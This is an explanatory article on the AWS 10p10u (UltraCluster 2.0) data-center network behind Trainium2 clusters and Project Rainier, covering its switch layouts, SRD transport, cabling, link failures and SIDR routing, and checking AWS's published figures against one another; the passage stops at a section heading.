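# The AWS 10p10u network and its role in Project Rainier

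## What the 10p10u network is and what its name promises

10p10u is the internal name Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses for the data-center network that connects the servers in its large AI clusters. Its public name is UltraCluster 2.0. AWS introduced it in 2023 for clusters of NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and also uses it for clusters of Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip. The best known Trainium2 cluster is Project Rainier, which AWS built for the AI company Anthropic. The "10p" stands for a capacity of ten petabits per second in some AWS statements and tens of petabits per second in others. The "10u" stands for a delay of under ten microseconds. Most of the public figures about the network come from AWS.

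### Why training one model takes a network

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, using trillions of fragments of text. Peter DeSantis, the AWS senior vice president who presented 10p10u in a keynote at the company's re:Invent conference in December 2024, said that even the largest single server would need centuries to train the biggest models. *Think in Context*, an unofficial transcript of the keynote, includes the explanation that followed.

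In data parallelism, developers divide each batch of training data equally among many servers. Each server computes on its part, then all the servers combine their results so that they again hold the same version of the model. This cycle repeats until the data runs out. No server can start the next batch until the combining is complete, so the slowest transfer delays the whole cluster and leaves some very expensive chips idle.

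The batch also has a maximum size, the global batch size, which is a tiny fraction of the training data, so adding servers gives each one a smaller part of the batch. Suppose, for illustration, that a batch takes 1,000 seconds of computing on one server and that combining the results always takes a tenth of a second. A thousand servers finish a batch in 1.1 seconds. Ten thousand finish it in 0.2 seconds, but half of that time is spent combining the results, so ten times as many servers are only five and a half times as fast. DeSantis put the practical limit of this method at a few thousand servers. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024), the press release from the same conference, also warns that a bigger cluster does not by itself train a model faster.

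Engineers can push the limit back in two ways. They can scale up, making each machine more powerful so that the job needs fewer of them, or scale out, joining more machines with a network fast enough that combining the results takes little time. AWS does both, and it uses 10p10u to scale out.

### The parts and the vocabulary

A link is a connection between two devices. In these clusters, most links are optical fiber with a laser module at each end. A switch is a device with many links that reads the address on each packet of data and forwards the packet toward its destination. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link or network can carry per second. Latency is the delay before data from one server reaches another.

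The size of a message determines whether capacity or latency matters more. Sending 100 kilobytes over a link of 200 gigabits per second takes four microseconds, so a latency of eight microseconds would account for most of the wait. Sending a gigabyte over the same link takes 40,000 microseconds, so that latency would add almost nothing. Training can involve large transfers and long chains of small ones, which is why AWS put both a capacity and a delay into the name.

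A Trainium2 server holds 16 chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024) describes a larger machine, the Trn2 UltraServer, which scales up by using NeuronLink, Amazon's short-range connection, to join four of these servers so that their 64 chips work as one. Short distances allow more wires and shorter delays, and DeSantis gave a delay of about one microsecond for NeuronLink. The joined servers can also read each other's memory directly. Traffic leaving the UltraServer goes through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network interface, onto the scale-out network.

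AWS's *Amazon EC2 UltraClusters* defines an UltraCluster as thousands of AI servers in one Availability Zone (a data center or group of data centers within a region), connected by a "petabit-scale nonblocking network". Nonblocking means that the network has enough capacity, in principle, for all the servers to send at full speed at once. EFA has its own series of version numbers, which makes the versions easy to mix up. The NVIDIA servers of 2023 came with second-generation EFA and the Trainium2 servers with the third generation, but AWS uses 10p10u for clusters of both kinds.

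### From 4,000 GPUs to 20,000

The first UltraClusters, which date from 2020, consisted of P4d servers, each with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs and four network connections of 100 gigabits per second. AWS already called the fabric (all the switches and links between the servers) petabit-scale in its launch post. Amazon advertised clusters of over 4,000 GPUs, which it said was twice as many as any other cloud provider offered. AWS later said that data took eight microseconds to get from server to server.

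The second generation arrived in July 2023 with the P5 server, which carries eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 Instances Powered by NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs* announced "second-generation EC2 UltraClusters" with room for more than 20,000 GPUs and lower latency. Each server had 3,200 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, eight times as much as a P4d. A full cluster also held five times as many GPUs as in 2020, so its servers could together send about forty times as much data.

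At re:Invent in November 2023, Dave Brown, the AWS vice president for computing and networking, said that connecting large numbers of GPUs called for new network layouts and that AWS was moving beyond the Clos design, the layered arrangement of switches common in large data centers. AWS did not use the name 10p10u in the announcement. Converge Digest's *Networking notes from AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) also reported that Anthropic's Claude was already using 10,000 GPUs.

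The name became public in September 2024, when Prasad Kalyanaraman, AWS's vice president of infrastructure services, wrote on Amazon's website that the company's engineers call UltraCluster 2.0 the "10p10u" network. He wrote that AWS had built it in seven months, which he credited to the company's years of designing its own network devices and software, and that its latency was 25% lower than the 2020 network's. The article does not include the date the network went into service. GIXtools' *AWS offers a glimpse of its AI networking infrastructure*, a repost of a report by the trade publication Network World, dates the introduction to 2023, which fits the P5 announcement.

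Kalyanaraman also claimed that the new network cuts the time to train a model by at least 15%. The article names no model, cluster size or baseline, so outsiders cannot check the figure. A faster network could plausibly save time, but only by reducing how long chips wait for data. If AWS compared the same chips on the old and new networks, they must have spent at least 15% of the old running time waiting. If it compared whole generations of servers, the figure would be much weaker evidence of the network's effect. A year later, in AWS's *Powering innovation at scale*, AWS vice president Barry Cooks made a much larger claim, writing that work which used to take weeks now takes days. That post gives no baseline either, and a network that saves 15% cannot account for such a change alone.

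### The keynote of December 2024

DeSantis gave the first detailed public presentation of the network at re:Invent in December 2024, during the keynote where Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown announced Project Rainier. The networking section begins about one hour and thirteen minutes into AWS's recording.

DeSantis said that AWS uses the network for both Trainium and NVIDIA clusters, though other wording from the talk suggests a narrower use. In the transcript, the network powers "our UltraServer Two cluster", which is almost certainly a slip or a mishearing for UltraCluster 2. Network World's report on the keynote, which GIXtools reposted, also describes 10p10u as a network specifically for UltraServers. The NVIDIA clusters came more than a year before the Trainium ones.

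DeSantis said that AWS can also scale the same network down to a few racks or up to several data center campuses.

The installation figures confirm that Trainium2 came late to the network. DeSantis said AWS had installed more than 3 million links in the 12 months before the keynote, or more than 8,000 a day, and that this was before the Trainium2 ramp had begun. Cooks later repeated the number as a total for 2024 without the remark about Trainium2, so a reader of that post alone could mistake it for the number of links in Rainier. The figure shows how fast AWS was building the network for its AI clusters in general, but it can't be used to estimate how many links Rainier has.

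### Petabits or petabytes

AWS staff have given several inconsistent explanations of the name since 2024. Kalyanaraman's own wording changed between the September 2024 article and an interview the following summer, which appears in SiliconANGLE's *AWS doubles down on AI-first infrastructure to meet soaring global demand* (2025).

| Date | Speaker or writer | Source | Capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
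| September 2024 | Kalyanaraman | Amazon | tens of petabits per second | round trip under 10 microseconds |
| December 2024 | DeSantis | *Think in Context* | tens of petabytes | under 10 microseconds |
| December 2024 | DeSantis | GIXtools | ten petabytes | under 10 microseconds |
| July 2025 | Kalyanaraman | SiliconANGLE | 10+ petabits per second | under 10 microseconds |
| September 2025 | Cooks | AWS | tens of petabits | under 10 microseconds between servers |

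A petabit is a million gigabits. A byte is eight bits, so ten petabytes per second would be 80 petabits per second. Network engineers normally count in bits and storage engineers in bytes, and the two units are easy to confuse in speech.

Another number from the keynote settles the question. DeSantis said, in both the transcript and the Network World report, that each Trainium2 UltraServer has "almost 13TB" of network bandwidth, and TB is the abbreviation for terabytes. The AWS launch notice gives 3.2 terabits per second for a server of 16 chips, which is 200 gigabits per second for each chip. An UltraServer has 64 chips:

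64 × 200 gigabits per second = 12,800 gigabits per second = 12.8 terabits per second

That matches the keynote's "almost 13" if the unit is terabits. AWS gives the same 12.8 terabits per second on its UltraCluster page. If the figure were 13 terabytes, each chip would have about 1,600 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, eight times what AWS sells. The keynote as reported therefore used bytes for a quantity that AWS specifies in bits. Either DeSantis misspoke or the captions introduced the error, and the "petabytes" a few sentences later very probably have the same origin. AWS's written statements from before and after the keynote all use petabits, so the "p" is best read as petabits per second.

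The "10" is harder to interpret. "Tens" would normally mean twenty or more, while the name and the "10+" of 2025 require only ten. The transcript and the Network World report differ on which of the two DeSantis said. None of these statements defines the capacity. It could be the total that all the servers can send at once, or the sum of all the links inside the network, which is larger because each packet crosses several links. Either total grows with the size of the cluster, and DeSantis specified only "thousands of servers". Ten petabits per second is best taken as the order of magnitude of a large 10p10u cluster's capacity.

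### Ten microseconds, one way or both

The delay is similarly ambiguous. Kalyanaraman's article gives a round trip of less than ten microseconds, which is the time for a message to reach another server and the answer to come back. Cooks wrote of under ten microseconds "between servers", which most readers would take to mean one direction. If both directions take equally long, Kalyanaraman's version is twice as strict as Cooks's.

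Figures in Kalyanaraman's article allow a rough check. The 2020 network had a latency of eight microseconds between servers, and the new one's is 25% lower, or six microseconds. If that is the time for one direction, a round trip takes twelve microseconds, which exceeds the ten in the name. If it is already the time for a round trip, the article is consistent, and one direction takes about three. It is also possible that the ten microseconds were always a one-way figure, as in Cooks's version, and that "round trip" was a mistake. The article's figures slightly favor the round trip, but AWS doesn't say how it measured any of them, including the message size, the distance between the servers, and whether the network was idle or busy. The safe reading is the weaker one, a delay of under ten microseconds from one server to another.

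## How data crosses the network: adapters, switches and layout

When a Trainium2 chip finishes its part of a batch, the results leave the UltraServer through a network adapter, pass through a switch in the same rack, and usually cross two more layers of switches on the way to another chip. AWS has named most of these parts but published few specifications. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), from the outside research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates many of the missing details.

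### From the chip to the rack switch

Normally a program asks the operating system to send data, and the operating system passes the data to the network adapter. EFA lets the program send its request directly to the adapter. On a Trainium2 server, the adapter can also take the data straight from the AI chip, so the transfer bypasses the server's main processor. The adapter splits the data into packets, adds the destination address to each and sends them over a short copper cable to the top-of-rack switch.

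AWS still relies on EFA for its newest machines. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman naming EFA as a reason customers run NVIDIA hardware on AWS. However, SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that OpenAI's cluster at AWS uses OpenAI's own protocol instead.

Patel and colleagues put the adapter speed at 200 gigabits per second for each chip in an UltraServer and up to 800 in an ordinary Trn2 server. Each chip has a limited number of high-speed lanes, and an UltraServer uses many of them for the NeuronLink cables between its four servers. AWS offers 200 per chip in both types of system, though the hardware may have room for more. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), the firm's follow-up, gives 200 as the Trainium2 speed.

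That is half of what an NVIDIA H100 gets in a P5 server. According to the follow-up, AWS considers 200 Gb/s enough for most Trainium3 machines too, partly because skilled developers can reduce the traffic. In pipeline parallelism, for example, each group of chips holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next group, but this makes the training code harder to maintain and debug.

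In the 2024 estimate, each rack of ordinary Trn2 servers has four switches of 12.8 terabits per second each. The rack's 32 chips could send a combined 25.6 terabits per second at 800 gigabits each, which would use half of the switches' 51.2-terabit capacity and leave the other half for links out of the rack. At 200 gigabits per chip, one 12.8-terabit switch would be enough. Patel and colleagues expected AWS to use 25.6-terabit switches built around Broadcom chips in the layers above. They also wrote that AWS avoids big modular switches because one failed chassis could disconnect hundreds of AI chips.

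SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that AWS connects the adapters for the AI chips and those for the servers' main processors to the same rack switches, so training shares the network with storage and other traffic. This corrected its 2024 assumption that training traffic had a network to itself.

### Layers of switches and parallel planes

No switch has enough ports for a whole cluster, so engineers arrange switches in layers. In a Clos network, every switch below the top layer uses half its ports for downward links and half for upward links, which keeps the network nonblocking. The number of ports per switch, *k*, determines how large the network can get.

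In a two-layer network of k-port switches, each bottom switch connects to k/2 servers and has one link to each of k/2 top switches. Each top switch can connect to k bottom switches, so the network has room for k × k/2 = k²/2 server connections.

A third layer joins several two-layer groups. The upper switches in each group must reserve half their ports for the new layer, so each group has only k/2 bottom switches and k²/4 server connections. The top switches can join k such groups, for k³/4 server connections in total.

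Operators can increase k without buying bigger switches by dividing each switch's capacity into more, slower ports. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AWS uses ports of 100 gigabits per second by default, where many operators use 400 or 800. The formulas show how much difference this makes:

| Switch capacity | Port speed | Ports (k) | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 terabits | 400 gigabits | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
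| 12.8 terabits | 100 gigabits | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 25.6 terabits | 100 gigabits | 256 | 32,768 | 4,194,304 |
| 51.2 terabits | 100 gigabits | 512 | 131,072 | 33,554,432 |

SemiAnalysis gives the same figures, 8,192 and 524,288, as numbers of GPUs, but a GPU with 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth needs four 100-gigabit connections. Those GPU counts are possible if the operator builds four copies of the network, called planes, and connects every GPU once to each plane. The networking project UCCL describes this arrangement in another system, where each adapter port splits into several slower ports, each leading to its own Clos network.

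In Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a conference talk, AWS engineer Stephen Callaghan also uses the word, describing a "flexible planar architecture" that AWS fits to the size of the building and the type of rack. In SemiAnalysis's account of the Trainium3 network, the planes begin above the rack switches. Dave Brown's remark in 2023 that AWS was moving beyond the Clos design may refer to planes, since the network SemiAnalysis describes still has layers but divides them into many parallel networks.

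AWS has not published the exact layout, so the following example is only an illustration. It uses SemiAnalysis's switch sizes, 100-gigabit ports and 1,024 UltraServers, which fill 2,048 racks and hold 65,536 chips.

- Each rack has one 12.8-terabit switch with 128 ports. The 32 chips use 64 of them, two per chip, and the other 64 lead to 64 different planes.
- Each plane has 16 middle switches of 25.6 terabits. A middle switch connects to 128 racks below it and has 128 links upward.
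- Eight top switches, also of 25.6 terabits, join the middle switches of each plane.

The network has 2,048 rack switches, 1,024 middle switches and 512 top switches. A packet for a chip in a distant rack crosses five switches: the sender's rack switch, a middle switch, a top switch, another middle switch and the destination's rack switch. It can go through any of the 512 top switches. If an entire plane fails, each rack loses one sixty-fourth of its outgoing capacity, or about 1.6%.

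The example also shows how one network's capacity could be described as both "ten" and "tens" of petabits per second. The chips together can send 13.1 petabits per second. Data crosses three layers of links (chips to rack switches, rack to middle switches, and middle to top switches), and each layer has that capacity, so the three layers total 39.3 petabits per second.

### How SRD uses the paths

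A switch with several suitable links normally chooses one by equal-cost multipath. It calculates a number from the addresses and other fields in the packet's header and uses that number to pick a link. Packets in the same flow, meaning one transfer between two endpoints, have the same values in those fields, so they follow the same path. This keeps them in order, but two large flows can end up on one link while another is unused.

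When a network carries only a few large flows, some often end up on the same link. If eight flows are assigned at random to eight links, the chance that each gets its own link is about one in 400, and on average almost three links carry nothing. Web traffic has many small flows, which even out across the links, but AI training has fewer, larger flows and is more prone to this problem.

*A Cloud-Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC*, by Shalev, Ayoub and colleagues, presents SRD as AWS's answer to uneven loads and the irregular delays caused by colliding flows. SRD sends the packets of one transfer over many paths without preserving their order. According to SemiAnalysis, the sender also steers packets away from congested paths. AWS claims that this lets it build very large networks without switches that have large packet buffers.

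*RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different AWS network, explains how protocols of this kind work with ordinary switches. The sender divides the data into tens of small flows and varies the fields that the switches use to pick a link, so that the flows take different paths. It measures the delay on each path and uses the result to help decide where to send more data. The receiver puts the data back in order before the application reads it.

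SRD guarantees that packets arrive but leaves their order to the software above it, according to the notes in *AWS SRD Scalable Reliable Datagram*. Reliable protocols generally guarantee delivery by having the receiver confirm what has arrived and the sender resend what is missing. A protocol that also guarantees order must hold back every later packet until the missing one arrives, whereas SRD can pass the later packets on immediately. The transfer still isn't complete until all the missing packets arrive, so a lost packet can delay the next training step.

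In 2025, SemiAnalysis was not convinced that EFA gives NVIDIA GPUs any advantage over competing networks, and it complained about a poor user experience. It considered EFA far better on Trainium, where AWS controls both the chips and the software.

### What ten petabits and ten microseconds allow

If the "10p" in the network's name is the total that all servers can send at once, the number of machines follows from their bandwidth in gigabits per second:

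10,000,000 ÷ 12,800 gigabits per UltraServer ≈ 780 UltraServers, or 50,000 Trainium2 chips

10,000,000 ÷ 400 gigabits per GPU = 25,000 GPUs

The GPU result is close to the "more than 20,000" that AWS announced for its P5 clusters in 2023, so ten petabits plausibly describes a full cluster of the first servers to use the network. Project Rainier had nearly 500,000 chips at its activation, about ten times the Trainium2 result.

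The delay limits how far apart the servers can be. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer in optical fiber, and Bernardi and colleagues use the same speed when they allow 1.5 microseconds for 300 meters. With a round trip of ten microseconds, the servers can therefore be at most one kilometer apart, or two kilometers if the ten microseconds are for one direction. Both limits assume that the adapters and switches add no delay.

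By one estimate, adapters and switches take up most of the ten microseconds. Patel and colleagues put packet latency at 6.5 microseconds for third-generation EFA, which Trainium2 uses. If that figure includes no long fiber, a one-way limit of ten microseconds leaves 3.5 for distance, or 700 meters of fiber. A round trip would take 13 microseconds even between neighboring racks, so the estimate suggests that the ten microseconds in the network's name is a one-way limit. The evidence is weak because the estimate comes without test conditions and puts second-generation EFA at 9 microseconds, where AWS's own figures imply 6.

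Better fiber allows slightly longer distances. In another of Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcripts, Rob Kennedy, AWS's vice president of network services, said that AWS had installed thousands of kilometers of hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass, and that it improved latency by 30%. That would reduce the delay to 3.5 microseconds per kilometer and extend the one-kilometer limit to 1.4 kilometers.

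Peter DeSantis said in the 2024 keynote that the same network can span several data center campuses, which is hard to reconcile with its ten-microsecond delay. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that AWS can connect the top switch layers of different buildings directly, using some optical modules that reach a few kilometers and others that reach a few hundred. These links can extend the network but can't keep the delay at ten microseconds, since 100 kilometers of fiber alone adds 500 microseconds in each direction. That would severely slow a long chain of small messages, but it would add only about 1% to the time for sending a gigabyte at 200 gigabits per second. A cluster can therefore cover several campuses if developers keep the frequent small exchanges within a building and send mainly large transfers between sites.

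### Top-of-rack switches or rails

AWS also had to decide which switch each chip connects to first. In a top-of-rack layout, all the chips in a rack connect to the switch or switches in that rack. In a rail layout, the first chip of every server connects to one switch, the second chip of every server to another, and so on.

Rails suit training because chips in the same position often hold the same part of the model and so need to combine their results. On a rail, most of these transfers cross only one switch and rarely meet other traffic. In a top-of-rack layout, they have to pass through higher layers of switches, where flows can collide. SemiAnalysis simulated a top-of-rack network and found that it could reach full speed, but with considerable congestion and much less steady throughput.

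AWS nevertheless chose top-of-rack switches for Trainium2. Copper cables are cheap and reliable but reach only a few meters, which is enough for a switch in the same rack. The switch for a rail may be several racks away, so many of its links need optical modules, which cost more, fail more often and were in short supply. According to Patel and colleagues, AWS tried rails internally but decided against them because it wanted reliability and quick deployment.

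Kennedy similarly described the choice as one between raw performance and resilience. With rails, a single failed link can force a training run to restart from its last saved state, and a large cluster has at least 250,000 links. Top-of-rack switches make it easier to route around a failure, but they use bandwidth less efficiently and let traffic from different chips interfere.

Kennedy did not mention that the resilience advantage applies only above the rack switch. Traffic can avoid a broken link there, but if the rack switch itself fails, every chip that depends on it loses the network. SemiAnalysis describes a Trainium3 design that reduces this risk by connecting each adapter to two rack switches.

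### UltraSwitch and UltraCluster 3

In December 2025, AWS presented UltraSwitch, its own attempt to combine the two layouts. This AWS-designed switch sits between the servers and the rest of the cluster, and routes traffic according to each chip's position, the layout of the cluster and the available capacity. It can send the traffic of all the chips in the same position through one plane, which creates a rail without special cabling. AWS can also choose a different pattern, such as spreading packets over all the planes, and change it later through software.

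AWS can keep a plane on standby and move traffic to it when another plane has a fault, which Callaghan compared to using a spare disk in a storage system. The switch keeps the rails in place during the move, and the server does not detect a loss of its link. AWS can also move traffic before a failure, when errors on a link start to increase, or during maintenance. To update the software of every optical module in a plane, it moves the traffic away, installs the update and moves the traffic back. AWS can give storage traffic its own plane, which is useful if storage and training share the network, as SemiAnalysis reported.

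Neither speaker compared training times with and without UltraSwitch. Kennedy said at one point in the talk that collisions are kept "to a minimum" and at another that packets never collide. The weaker claim is more credible, particularly during failures, when the same traffic has fewer links to use.

UltraSwitch belongs to UltraCluster 3, the successor to the 10p10u generation. Callaghan said one fabric can now connect from a couple of hundred to potentially 50,000 GPUs, more than double the 2023 figure. AWS can also join several buildings into one cluster, for installations of millions of GPUs. Converge Digest reported one million Trainium chips for UltraCluster 3.

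If the limit of 50,000 applies to Trainium as well, a cluster of a million chips needs at least twenty fabrics. Kennedy spoke of nonblocking fabrics connecting more than a million chips, but that would require as much capacity between the fabrics as inside them. Neither talk gave the capacity of the links between fabrics.

### The random layout AWS uses elsewhere

In 2026 AWS revealed that it had dropped the layered design in many of its other data centers. The replacement, called Resilient Network Graphs (RNG), has no upper layers. Each rack switch connects directly to a nearly random selection of other rack switches, and packets travel through several of them. Bernardi and colleagues calculate that such a network costs 9% to 45% less than a layered one with the same ratio of server bandwidth to network capacity. *How flat is replacing fat in AWS data center networks* (Comandur, 2026) reports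 69% fewer routers and calls RNG the default for most new AWS data centers.

The AI clusters are an exception. InfoQ's *AWS Replaces Fat-Tree Data Center Networks with Random Graph Theory* says the random layout has been the default for most new non-GPU builds since April 2026. It is unclear whether "non-GPU" includes Trainium, but Bernardi and colleagues leave large-scale AI training on any chip to future work. They write that such training may need rails, or groups of racks with plenty of capacity among themselves, which a random layout lacks.

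## Cables, optical links and recovery from failures

A layered network with many planes works only if every cable leads to the right switch. In the illustrative network of 1,024 UltraServers and 64 planes, 131,072 links connect the rack switches to the middle switches, and another 131,072 connect the middle switches to the top switches. The total of 262,144 is close to the quarter of a million links that AWS mentions for large clusters.

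Each rack needs one link to every plane. Suppose an installer swaps one rack's cable to plane 5 with another rack's cable to plane 6. The first rack now has two links to plane 6 and none to plane 5, so packets can't reach it through plane 5. Both cables still carry light, so checking only for a signal would not reveal the mistake.

### Moving the wiring work to the factory

For years AWS relied on patch panels, which are boards of sockets where the cables from many switches meet. Installers create the wiring pattern by choosing which sockets to connect. In *AWS re:Invent 2024 Monday Night Live Keynote With Peter Desantis*, the *Think in Context* transcript, DeSantis said that the panels had served AWS well but were getting messy. 10p10u needs far more cables than earlier networks, and AWS was installing it faster.

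AWS responded with the trunk connector, which combines 16 fiber-optic cables into one. Factory workers assemble the bundle, so an installer plugs in one connector instead of 16. DeSantis said this nearly eliminates connection errors. That is plausible for the fibers inside a trunk, but an installer could still plug the whole trunk into the wrong socket. If each link in the illustrative network used one of the 16 cables, installers would handle 16,384 trunks instead of 262,144 separate cables.

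According to DeSantis, trunk connectors speed up the installation of AI racks by 54%. A ten-hour job would now take 4.6 hours if this means that installation time fell by 54%, or 6.5 hours if it means that crews worked 54% faster.

Another AWS device, the Firefly plug, lets technicians test cables before the servers arrive. Testing a link normally requires a working device at each end, but the plug takes the place of the missing device and reflects the light back. If the signal returns too weak or not at all, something is wrong between the source and the plug. According to Kazuya's transcript of Stephen Callaghan's 2025 talk, technicians can test a long route one segment at a time, potentially days before the rack ships.

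The plug also keeps dust out of the connection. The light-carrying core of a long-distance fiber is about a hundredth of a millimeter wide, so even a tiny particle can weaken the signal.

Callaghan also presented a newer "ganged" connector, which holds four smaller connectors of 16 fibers each, so an installer can connect 64 fibers at once. It clicks into place and presses the fibers together with the right force, which no longer depends on the installer. Technicians can still remove one of the four smaller connectors to look for a fault.

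In an AWS study, the ganged connector reduced link failures by 36% and the time to cable a rack by 76%. Callaghan did not say what AWS compared the connector with, so the 76% can't be combined with the earlier 54%. The reduction in failures suggests that bad connections, rather than worn-out lasers, caused at least a third of the failures with the older design.

AWS also moved complicated wiring into factory-made hardware for RNG, the random layout in many of its other data centers. Matt Rehder of AWS said in Fierce Network's *AWS turns flat network theory into hyperscale reality*, "You can't just have spaghetti cables running all over the place." AWS's solution, the ShuffleBox, is an unpowered box that rearranges the fibers inside it so the cables outside can follow an orderly pattern. Bernardi and colleagues say this makes RNG about as complex to cable as a layered network. AWS has not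 said whether its AI clusters use ShuffleBoxes.

### Copper and optical links

An optical link has a transceiver at each end that converts electrical signals into light and incoming light back into electrical signals. The transceiver's laser can fail, and Patel and colleagues estimate that an optical link lasts 1 million to 10 million hours on average. Their typical figure for copper, which carries the electrical signal directly and needs no laser, is about 100 million hours.

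Optical links also flap, meaning they stop working and then recover after anything from a couple of microseconds to several seconds. Laser problems and overheating can cause this. Patel and colleagues suggest that copper's much lower risk of flapping may matter even more than its longer life. A flapping link can be harder to handle than a dead one because the network may start using it again just before the next interruption.

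Copper cables can carry a signal only a few meters, and that distance shrinks as speeds rise. In Wing's *Light, Radio, and the Race to Replace Copper*, an article from an investment firm, Marvell chief executive Matt Murphy puts the limit at about 5 meters for a lane running at 100 gigabits per second and 2.5 meters at 200. A cable can contain several lanes. Marvell sells chips for optical links, so it benefits when customers replace copper.

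Copper cables are also thick. Rob Kennedy said in 2025 that hundreds of thousands of them would not fit in the limited rack space.

According to Patel and colleagues, AWS uses copper for the short cables from the adapters to the rack switch and to join several small switches in one rack. AWS uses these groups of small switches instead of large modular switches.

Kennedy presented ultra-short-reach optics as a replacement for copper within a rack and between racks. According to Kazuya's transcript of the talk, AWS limits the cable length and the number of connectors, which allows designs and manufacturing methods that ordinary optical modules can't use. Kennedy claimed these optics are more reliable than copper, with a threefold improvement for the links between servers and the network.

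The claim is hard to assess because Kennedy gave no failure rate and did not make clear what the threefold improvement is relative to. If it is relative to copper, Patel and colleagues' estimate would imply an average life of 300 million hours, 30 to 300 times that of ordinary optics. If it is relative to ordinary optics, the new links would last 3 million to 30 million hours, still shorter than the estimate for copper. AWS's own copper links may fail more often than Patel and colleagues assume.

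AWS reported further progress at re:Invent in December 2026. Links are much less likely to fail with Trainium3 than with Trainium2, according to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西). Zhidongxi gives no percentage and doesn't say whether the new optics are the reason.

### How often a large fabric loses a link

The more links a fabric has, the more often one of them fails. If each link counts as one part that can fail, the average time between failures in a fabric of 250,000 optical links is:

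1,000,000 hours ÷ 250,000 = 4 hours

10,000,000 hours ÷ 250,000 = 40 hours

At the estimated failure rate, a 30-day training run would have between 18 and 180 link failures, or one every 4 to 40 hours. If the estimate applies to a single transceiver, the interval halves to between 2 and 20 hours, because each link has two transceivers. An all-copper fabric of the same size would lose a link about every 17 days, but copper can't reach across a building. These figures do not include flapping.

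Kennedy said that AWS had installed more than 40 million ports for AI traffic in three years. If every port held an optical module with an average life of 1 million to 10 million hours, 4 to 40 modules would fail every hour. The real number should be lower, since many ports use copper.

When a link fails, the packets on it are lost and the whole cluster may have to wait while SRD resends them. If the resent packets arrive soon enough, training continues after a short pause. If the communication software times out first, the job stops and has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of the training run.

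A restart wastes far more computing time than a pause. In the illustrative cluster of 65,536 chips, a one-second pause wastes about 18 chip-hours. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash destroys half an hour of work on average, or almost 33,000 chip-hours, and restarting takes more time. With a crash every four hours, the cluster would spend an eighth of its time repeating work.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the amount of work lost in a failure. Patel and colleagues describe Trainium software that quickly saves checkpoints to a server's own memory or drives, then copies them to a second server in case the first one crashes. AWS says the software can schedule the copying for times when the training job is not using the network.

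Many link failures need not cause a crash. Drew Alduino, an engineer at Meta, told Converge Digest that a failed plug-in optical module might disable a single link, which a scale-out network can easily route around. The length of the interruption then depends on how quickly the switches reroute traffic.

### How SIDR divides the work

Each switch has a forwarding table that lists which links it can use for each destination. DeSantis compared these tables to maps and said that an AI network's map may have to cover hundreds of thousands of paths. The map has to change every time an optical link fails.

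A central controller could do this for the whole network. It would collect the state of every link, calculate the best routes and send new tables to the switches. However, information about a failure has to reach the controller first, and then it may have to update thousands of switches. If the controller itself fails, the network can no longer adapt.

Switches in large networks therefore usually work out routes among themselves, using protocols such as OSPF (Open Shortest Path First) or BGP (Border Gateway Protocol). With OSPF, switches share the state of their links until they all have the same map of the network, and each calculates its own routes. With BGP, each switch sends its neighbors a list of the destinations it can reach, and they update their routing tables and pass the information on. Neither protocol depends on a single controller, but information about a failure takes time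 to spread. Until all the tables are updated, some switches may keep sending packets toward the broken link.

SIDR, AWS's own protocol for these networks, combines the two approaches. A central planner processes the network's layout in advance and sends the result to all the switches. When a link fails, the switches use that information to choose new routes without waiting for the planner, so in principle they can respond even if it is temporarily unavailable.

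AWS has not disclosed exactly what the planner sends. The data could include backup routes, which AWS already uses on the backbone between its regions. Callaghan said the backbone's controllers calculate a backup for each segment of a path, avoiding physical routes that could fail at the same time as the original.

AWS also has a management system called AIDN (AWS Intent Driven Network), which sits above several routing systems. Engineers define "intents", the behavior they expect from the network. AWS's summary of a 2023 talk by Callaghan covers both AIDN and SIDR. In 2025, Callaghan said that a couple of commands to the controller can change the behavior of hundreds of thousands of switches.

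Such a powerful controller could also spread a mistake widely. According to the summary, AWS uses automated reasoning, which checks systems with formal logic, to keep its networks reliable. The summary doesn't say whether AWS checks SIDR's plans this way.

### One failed link, step by step

Suppose an optical module fails on the link between rack A and plane 5 of the illustrative network. AWS has not published such an example, but the layout determines much of what has to happen:

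1. The switches at both ends detect that the link is down.
2. Rack A's switch removes the link from its table and sends outgoing packets through the other 63 planes. It can do this alone.
3. Packets for rack A continue to arrive through plane 5. They reach a middle switch that has no other link to rack A, and the top switches in that plane can't get around it either.
4. The other 2,047 rack switches have to stop using plane 5 for packets to rack A. They can still use it for other destinations.
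5. A technician replaces the module, and the switches start using the link again.

The fourth step is the hardest. Clad (2026) explains in *IP Fast Reroute for AI/ML Fabrics* that a layered network offers many ways up but usually only one way down from the top switch to the destination. If the last downward link fails, the nearest switch that can choose another route may be the sender's rack switch, three hops away. SIDR therefore needs a way to notify switches of distant failures, which AWS has not described.

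Until the other racks change their routes, rack A could lose up to 100 gigabits of incoming data per second. Over half a second, that is up to 6.25 gigabytes, which SRD would have to resend. The loss may be smaller because SRD can move traffic to other paths before the switches update their tables.

A failure higher in the network may only reduce capacity. In the example, each middle switch can have 16 links to each top switch in its plane. If one fails, every destination remains reachable through the other 15, but capacity between the two switches falls by about 6%. Clad warns that a system which treats connections only as "up" or "down" may keep sending the same amount of traffic and cause congestion. Kennedy said that SIDR detects congestion as well as failures, but did not explain how it decides how much traffic to move.

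### How fast SIDR recovers

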